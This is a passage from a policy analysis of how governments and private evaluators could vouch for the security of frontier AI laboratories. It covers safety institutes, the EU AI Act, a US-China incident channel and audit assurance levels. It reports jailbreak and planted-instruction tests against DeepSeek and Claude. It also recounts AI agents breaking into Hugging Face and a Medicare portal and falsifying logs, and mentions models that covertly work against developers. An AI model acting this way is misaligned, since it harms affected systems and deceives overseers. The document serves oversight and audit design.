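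The center's position in government is also weak. In May 2026 it still had no permanent legal standing, and its director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Burns had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his removal could be defended as a precaution against a conflict of interest. But the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and foreign readers could reasonably conclude that a CAISI director who displeased the White House would not last long. The center's findings could then be biased for or against a company depending on whether the White House favoured it.

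### Britain as partner and critic

In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published joint reports on two American models they had tested before release. The November report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covered OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, cyber attacks and software development. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the American team's 40 cyber challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

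In the Claude report, the American testers also reported that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. An American agency was therefore willing to publish an unwelcome finding about an American company. By Myers's reasoning about biased advisers, the finding deserves more weight than praise from the same agency would. However, this evidence comes from an earlier administration, and the institute has since changed its name and leadership.

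The American and British institutes each ran their own tests, but both had limited time and depended on access the company granted. Neither could tell from a model's answers how well the company guarded the weights. In terms of the earlier calculation, the second signature was therefore partly independent evidence about the model's behaviour, but added no evidence about whether the weights could be stolen.

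UK AISI has become more willing to criticise in public. In May 2024 it reported that five models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colour names, so customers could not tell which companies to avoid. In August and September 2026 it published unfavourable findings on American models while relying on the companies' cooperation for access.

An ally can therefore disagree publicly, at least about how a model behaves. That makes British praise more informative, because foreigners now know the institute sometimes withholds it. But the companies may have accepted the criticism fairly easily. They learn about flaws before criminals exploit them, they can fix many of them by retraining the model or adding filters, and their competitors' models have similar problems.

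Britain's freedom to report a jailbreak is weak evidence that it could report that a laboratory could not keep out Chinese spies, or that the NSA had a hidden copy of the weights. The first finding would be far more awkward than a jailbreak because it would show Beijing where to look, and British officials might themselves want to suppress it. The second would be harder still to publish, since British and American intelligence agencies work together more closely than almost any others. The Maximator countries kept quiet about Crypto's devices for the same kind of reason.

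Access could also end abruptly, as the June 2026 directive showed. An institute that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, and outsiders cannot tell how many findings it chose not to publish.

### Ten institutes and one model

A wider group of governments tests models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which helped convene them, presented the network as a way to build a shared scientific basis for AI safety.

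In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, on its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to add information absent from a text it had been given. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that small differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise in early 2025 compared safeguards in ten languages, and a third, later that year, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to cyber attacks.

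These institutes could all run the same model and repeat a test as often as they liked, yet minor choices of method still affected the scores. Joint security reviews would be harder, because reviewers could not test a laboratory's defences at their own facilities and those defences would keep changing. The members of the Common Criteria arrangement had a similar difficulty with their deeper evaluations.

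The exercise also required no trust between the members, because Llama's weights were public and no member had to show the others anything secret. Officials in the network got practice in comparing methods, which a joint review would need, but the exercise did not show whether a government would let nine others into a closed laboratory.

### Judging a rival's champions

CAISI's most detailed published criticism is of Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on CAISI to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party positions. In September 2025 it released an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

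CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own servers. It reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best Chinese one, and that the differences in security were larger. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them, and in simulation they sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

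Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The argument would apply equally to a German ministry that relies on OpenAI.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that the evaluation had shown no backdoor, malicious code or hidden transfer of data. He was right to distinguish between a model that criminals can easily misuse and one that its maker has rigged. In a *Nature* paper earlier that month, DeepSeek had rated its R1 model's own safety as moderate and said that the filters around its online service raised this considerably. CAISI tested the model without those filters, which was a fair test for a company that downloads the weights but less informative for users of DeepSeek's website.

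CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek matched its government's interests, so foreigners should trust it less than they would the same verdict from a Chinese institute. But they can check it, because anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and try the same attacks. CAISI's detailed figures are therefore easier to check than a bare American statement that OpenAI is secure, even though CAISI had a stronger motive to find fault with a Chinese model.

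Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk analysis of Chinese and American models that covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and deception. The institute concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds it considered intolerable. Clearing the American models went against the institute's presumed bias, but it cleared Chinese models by the same standard, and a high threshold would have made both look safe. Neither side's work covered how the other's laboratories guard unreleased weights.

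### What China checks at home

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing opinion to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

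Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, including subversion, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. A few provisions come closer to laboratory security. Under these, companies should separate the computers on which they train models from those on which they run them, to prevent leaks and improper access, and should check their software for backdoors. Unlike RAND's levels, the standard does not grade defences by the attackers they could stop.

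The regulator publishes the names of registered services, 302 by the end of 2024, but not their scores or which services failed. Lizzeri's monopoly certifier likewise prefers to reveal only that a product passed, although here at least the standard is public. A foreign reader can infer that a listed service met the Communist Party's requirements on content. The rules do not apply to companies that serve only customers abroad, so the list may not cover the version that a foreigner uses.

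The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank, and speaks for them abroad. Its members do serious technical work, but the association has mainly been used for dialogue and research, and several members build models themselves or advise the ministries that promote the industry. If it co-signed for a Chinese laboratory, it would face the same doubts that CAISI would face in the United States. It would also be doubted because its members are less free to contradict their government in public.

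Beijing has already given something like an assurance about state access to data. In February 2025, as Australia, South Korea and others were barring DeepSeek from government devices, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That statement covers only illegal collection and storage, and China's National Intelligence Law makes cooperation with the intelligence agencies a legal duty, so it could be true even if those agencies read every query. An American promise that agencies obtain data only as the law permits would have the same defect for foreigners, because Section 702 allows those agencies to monitor them.

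### Europe's power to demand answers

The European Union can regulate American and Chinese AI labs without their governments' consent, because its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty covers the weights and the buildings that house them, which the tests of behaviour do not.

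Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials need to investigate a risk to the whole Union, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code.

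The Commission gained the power to enforce these provisions on 2 August 2026, and it made requests about security practices that month. A company that answers falsely or refuses to answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Fearon's terms, the threat of a fine ties the company's hands, and it comes from a foreign authority with no stake in protecting the company. The company's answer to the Commission is therefore better evidence than its press releases or its home state's praise, provided that officials can detect a false answer.

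Documents alone may not be enough to check a lab's security. A security plan describes locks and rules, but only an inspection or a simulated attack shows whether they work. The Act's wording on evaluations also fits testing a model better than testing a building. Under the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, companies are asked to name the attackers they mean to stop. The code lists insiders and non-state outsiders, and leaves companies to add any others they expect. A company could satisfy much of this with defences near RAND's SL3, well short of what a foreign ministry would want against a leading intelligence service.

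European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so an Australian or Indian ministry would learn little when a company gives those officials a satisfactory answer, though it might learn more if they fined the company. Europe also has its own AI companies, such as France's Mistral, and an American company would certainly bring this up if the Commission ruled against it.

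The Act is weakest on undisclosed state access. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably does not cover models on classified American networks. A company could hardly give the Commission a copy of an order that American law forbade it to mention. If the Commission sent experts, the US government could forbid the company to admit them. The EU could then fine the company or restrict its model, as EASA kept the 737 MAX grounded, but it still would not know what the laboratory's files contained.

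### What Australia learned

None of these arrangements entitles a government to prompt notice when another country's laboratory causes trouble on its territory. Australia had such a case in 2026. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because nearly 700 agents built with its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, part of its Medicare system. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, mentions both incidents in an article on crisis channels.

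So the Australian public had a statement from its own government, a US ally and a founding member of the testing network. VOA does not identify who first reported the intrusion, which would be useful for other allies to know. If OpenAI or Washington told Canberra promptly, they volunteered bad news about a leading American company, and their later assurances would deserve more trust. If Australian staff found the intrusion themselves, other governments should wonder what they have missed on their own networks.

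The breach also involved a risk that the usual meaning of laboratory security leaves out. RAND's levels describe how well a laboratory keeps attackers out. In the Medicare case, as at Hugging Face, the problem began with a company's own agent and reached somebody else's computers. A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still let this happen, so an ally that receives an assurance should ask whether it covers the company's control of its own models.

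The agents at Hugging Face also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Reviewers of a lab rely heavily on logs to determine who accessed the weights and when, so they would have to ask whether anyone, including the lab's own models, could have altered them.

### An alarm line between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have discussed how to warn each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for such incidents. He wanted the two leading AI powers to become more transparent. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) also reports the account from China's state news agency, which mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

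Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the main points of the official White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, and planned to hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The main points include no laboratory inspections and no way to verify what either side reports.

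Trump gave a reason for keeping it that way. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year. A government that believes it is ahead has little to gain from showing its laboratories to a rival, even if it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

China's list of eight points of consensus from the summit also included the dialogue and the channel. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the name "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name itself matters little, but the difference shows that two governments can give different accounts of what they agreed at the same meeting, so a joint assurance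 about a laboratory would need a single agreed text.

The plans were a little more specific by November, when Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If Beijing knew how American officials tested a model, it could better judge how far to trust their approval without seeing the model. But it would not know whether they had applied the method honestly, and tests of behaviour would still not cover the weights.

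The alarm line was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other, he said, and would probably need technical staff for the work.

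Until they agree on that threshold, the governments will learn almost nothing from silence on the line. A month without messages could mean that nothing happened, that a company kept an incident from its government, or that the government decided the incident was too small to mention. A warning would be easier to believe, because a state that admits its laboratory has lost control of an agent is reporting against its own interest.

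The line is also poorly suited to detecting theft. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital, but the theft of model weights may cause no visible harm for months. If Chinese spies had stolen an American model, Washington would be unlikely to ask Beijing for help, and Beijing would not report the theft.

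Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions. Washington had not yet published its own account of the talks when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described China's.

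The next day Bessent was more definite on American television. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He offered no way to check compliance, and it is hard to imagine one that both armies would accept soon. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips.

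Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argued for regular contact before a crisis. Such contact could help prepare for inspection, since officials who had exchanged several accurate warnings would at least have a record to judge each other by.

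### A security group for allies

Washington has made a broader offer to its partners. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration falls under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the declaration's full text.

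The declaration commits its signatories in principle to protect "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure together. Sensitive technologies are those whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, including software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. That description fits the weights of a frontier model well, although the text never mentions weights or laboratories. Critical infrastructure ranges from ports to the digital platforms that coordinate supplies. The signatories resolved to establish working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on "SI security and resilience".

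Allied governments could use that group to agree on a security standard or to examine laboratories together, but the declaration doesn't oblige them to. It gives no member the right to visit another's laboratories, see an assessment or publish a dissent, and it sets no required security level. It condemns "undue access" to sensitive technology only by outsiders hostile to the group, and it includes no procedure for a signatory worried about the NSA to raise the matter.

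The group's membership would affect how credible a joint finding was. Britain and Japan have institutes that test models, while other signatories matter more as investors, chip makers or hosts of data centres. All ten have an interest in the group's success, and a finding that an American laboratory was insecure would embarrass the United States, which founded it. But they also share Washington's interest in preventing theft.

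The American official in charge told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The Commission would be an especially useful member because it can already demand answers from the companies under its own law and would not depend on what the group chose to show it. China did not sign, and its foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings in AI. China would probably treat a security finding by this group as a statement by the United States and its partners, unless it could check some of the evidence itself.

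## Observed practice: private evaluators as co-signers

A private evaluator answers to no intelligence service and has no alliance to protect, so a ministry that doubts both Washington and London might still believe it. To be a credible co-signer, the evaluator needs its own evidence, control over what it publishes, income that doesn't depend on the laboratory or the home state, and staff whom the foreign audience does not regard as the home state's people.

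Evaluators themselves have asked for most of this. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside assessors who work inside a laboratory. It asks companies to give these evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, and full editorial control apart from a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

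These conditions would make evaluators independent of companies, but not of governments. One signatory, Vinh Nguyen, used to be the NSA's chief AI officer. His support may reassure American readers, but it could well make readers in Beijing suspicious.

### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for private audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its head, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine whole companies, including how well they protect models and user data from theft. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Like the Common Criteria levels, AALs do not measure how safe the audited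 subject is, so a high-level audit could conclude that a laboratory's defences are terrible.

| Level | Access | Duration | Main methods | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Online queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Tests for dangerous capabilities, document review, some interviews | Gaps between paperwork and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
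| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | Months at least | Repeating the company's own tests, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Corrupted monitoring tools, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
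| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus logs that reveal tampering, and short-notice visits to sites | Continuous | Hardware that proves what it is running, destructive tests of sample hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year, which is little for a company that builds frontier models. Feasibility is a harder problem than cost, because AAL-4 did not appear feasible at any price in January 2026.

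Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception on any significant scale. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence but assume their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can see everything and would catch most concealment, but they still have to trust their monitoring tools. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 auditors assume the company will cheat if it can, so they attack the monitoring tools too. The plan calls this level "treaty-grade" because it borrows from arms control, and suggests using it to verify US-Chinese cooperation on baseline safety and security standards.

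The same audit can therefore reassure an ally, such as Britain, much more than a rival, such as China. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AAL-2 team passes 95% of secure laboratories, 10% of careless ones, and 90% of those that deliberately hide their weaknesses. An ally that thinks 80% of insecure laboratories are careless and the rest hide their weaknesses should raise its confidence that a laboratory is secure from 50% to 79% when the team passes it. A rival that also starts at 50% but expects every insecure laboratory to hide its weaknesses should raise its confidence only to 51%.

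### When the state may be the deceiver

The plan is designed to catch a deceptive company, and several of its safeguards weaken if the home state is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 will probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. A government suspected of secretly holding the weights would then help decide what the auditors could learn.

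Rewards for whistleblowers would also work less well for exposing a classified order than for exposing a hidden training run, because the employee may go to prison instead of collecting a bounty. Hardware that proves what it is running is only as trustworthy as its manufacturer, which the home state may also influence.

The audit would also have to cover weights held outside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a laboratory's best-behaved product and overlook riskier versions elsewhere, including weights moved to a data centre that a customer controls. OpenAI's model at Los Alamos is a publicly disclosed example of weights on a customer's computer. An auditor hired by OpenAI could confirm how the company sent the model there, but would need the government's permission to find out what has happened to it since.

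Some AAL-4 methods would still make secret access harder. If a tamper-evident log recorded every export of the weights, the state would have to bypass the log or persuade company staff to disguise the entry. More people would then have to keep the secret. The auditors would miss any copy made before the log existed, so an audit could support a claim about secret access after the log began much better than a claim about earlier access.

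### The auditor in the White House Accord

The companies' existing commitments are much more modest. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should control the risks of their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

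The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also stop their models from breaking into other people's systems. Mascellino lists no control against theft of model weights, so a laboratory could pass an audit even if a foreign service had already copied its weights.

The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, which is useful to shareholders but helps a foreign ministry only if someone publishes the findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that, without uniform rules, evaluators are on the weaker side of a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research also told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside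 the specific settings of the test.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI has given the most detail on what outsiders may do inside a laboratory. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said they also supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blog thezvi sets out the terms in detail.

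| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and perhaps its monitoring | Not announced | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
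| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its staff can study relevant code, data and training records and query unfinished models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though they can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

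OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical infeasibility or the need to protect intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports. It may not do either merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

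Apollo can't always publish what it found, but it did win a valuable concession, the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions have affected them.

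### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She said employees help an outsider find blind spots. thezvi objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

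OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the contact for two of the evaluators. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The three have an obvious grievance, but they also know better than most how OpenAI deals with outside assessors. thezvi thinks the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking freely to assessors, because the official reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration.

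Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what the assessors examine. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who runs the company's outside assurance work, said that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said that the assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

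The assessors' own earlier statements support OpenAI's critics, although OpenAI can fairly say that no law required it to give outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the agreement, stated that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo then accepted less. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo publishes an inconclusive report and explains why it is inconclusive, foreign readers will at least have reason to believe its next one.

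Time may be as serious a constraint as access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit only six days on site, in three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people for four months is a clear improvement, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

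### Nobody has been hired to check the locks

None of the four agreements covers protecting OpenAI's weights from theft, or any access the US government may have to them. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. The work is relevant to theft only because Apollo's findings could reveal one kind of insider threat, a model that covertly works against its developers and might copy its own weights or help someone else copy them.

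GovAI's recommendations come slightly closer because they include the security controls and permissions that companies apply to AI agents in their own systems, but they do not prioritize protection against spies or bribed employees. Of the proposals for private assessment, only the AVERI plan clearly makes theft part of the auditor's job. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that protect their public service well and their weights poorly, and report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

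The assessors' names could therefore mislead people abroad. If Apollo and METR publish favourable reports, an American official might truthfully say that independent experts had examined OpenAI from the inside, and a foreign listener might assume that they had examined its defences. Their signatures would provide almost no evidence about protection against theft or state access (a likelihood ratio of about 1), because they would sign just as readily whether or not the weights were safe.

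The assessors mostly specialise in how models behave, so, like CAISI, they would need different staff to judge those defences. Many companies already pay outside firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A laboratory could hire such a firm to test the security of its weights, but it would have little reason to publish the result unless the firm failed to get in.

### Money, nationality and the law

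METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories, but it has not had full control over what it publishes. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Readers cannot know what the team would have refused to approve, though they can give METR some credit for disclosing the requirement.

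Anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full reports and said that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

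Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a British firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. A foreign reader should ask whether Anthropic may approve Faculty's reports, and what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

Personal ties are harder to avoid than financial ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former laboratory employees make good evaluators. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating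 it, but this rule does not cover personal ties.

Some White House officials also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. That may hurt the evaluators in Washington, but it should make them slightly more credible abroad, because a group the administration dislikes is less likely to do it favours.

The evaluators' nationality counts against them, especially in China. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based in California, and Apollo started in London. A German ministry might not mind, but a Chinese one would notice that all four work under the laws of the United States or Britain, its closest intelligence partner, and that those governments could order them to keep quiet.

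Security clearances make this worse. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 auditors may need them. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, who accept a lifelong duty to protect classified information. A cleared auditor might find proof that an agency secretly held the weights and be unable to publish it, or even to explain why a report was late. An uncleared auditor could speak more freely but might never see the proof.

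The law can also keep foreigners out altogether. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rules in force determine whether a given security plan or set of weights is controlled, and the government can change them quickly. After the directive of June 2026, which cut off every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models, no laboratory could safely promise a foreign evaluator a full year's access.

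### Who picks the signatories

Separate teams that examine the same question can catch one another's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4 to involve several independently selected teams with "no shared dependencies". OpenAI's four assessors do not meet that description, because OpenAI chose them all and gave each a different question. Each claim will therefore have only one assessor's signature, with no second team confirming the answer.

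Extra teams also add little if they share a blind spot. If three teams as reliable as the independent co-signer in the theory section all sign, and their errors are unrelated, a ministry that began at 50% can be 99% confident that the laboratory is secure. But if one insecure laboratory in ten hides a weakness from all outsiders, so that every team treats it as secure, three signatures justify only 90% confidence, and more signatures cannot raise it above 91%. After the third team, the ministry would do better to negotiate for access to what the teams could not see than to add a fourth.

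Foreign audiences could choose some of the reviewers. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator, and the two appointees choose a third. A home state could likewise let Germany or India name one member of an audit team from a list of qualified people, while keeping a limited right to object to candidates it considers a security risk. If it vetoed every candidate more suspicious than itself, foreign audiences could take that as a reason to doubt its assurances.

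A member chosen by a rival might refuse to sign for political reasons. China's second halt on Japanese seafood, for example, followed a quarrel over Taiwan. Other governments would learn little from a refusal without reasons. If every member has to publish reasons, those governments can check whether the objection describes a real weakness and whether the other members have answered it. The panel should agree to this rule and set a publication date before it starts, so that nobody can suppress a dissent by delaying the report. The Boeing panel also did not require its members to agree.

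An evaluator that fears a secret order could also publish a monthly statement that no government has restricted its findings, and stop if that is no longer true. Internet companies have used such statements, known as warrant canaries. They work best for an evaluator outside the home state's jurisdiction, since it is unclear whether a government could legally force a domestic one to keep publishing a false statement.

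Scientists from rival countries could sign the same assurance. In September Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, though some observers told Curi that competition made this unlikely. A competitor's approval would carry weight, but the competitor could also use the review to learn how its rival's models work. University scientists with no stake in a laboratory would be easier to admit, much like the Chinese experts on the IAEA's Fukushima task force.

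A Chinese scientist who approved an American laboratory's defences would be going against the bias that other governments would expect. But the scientist would probably need Beijing's consent to sign. Other governments could then treat the signature almost as an official Chinese statement, and should discount it if Beijing had received something in return. An American scientist would be freer to approve a Chinese laboratory's defences, but other governments would ask how much China had let that scientist see.

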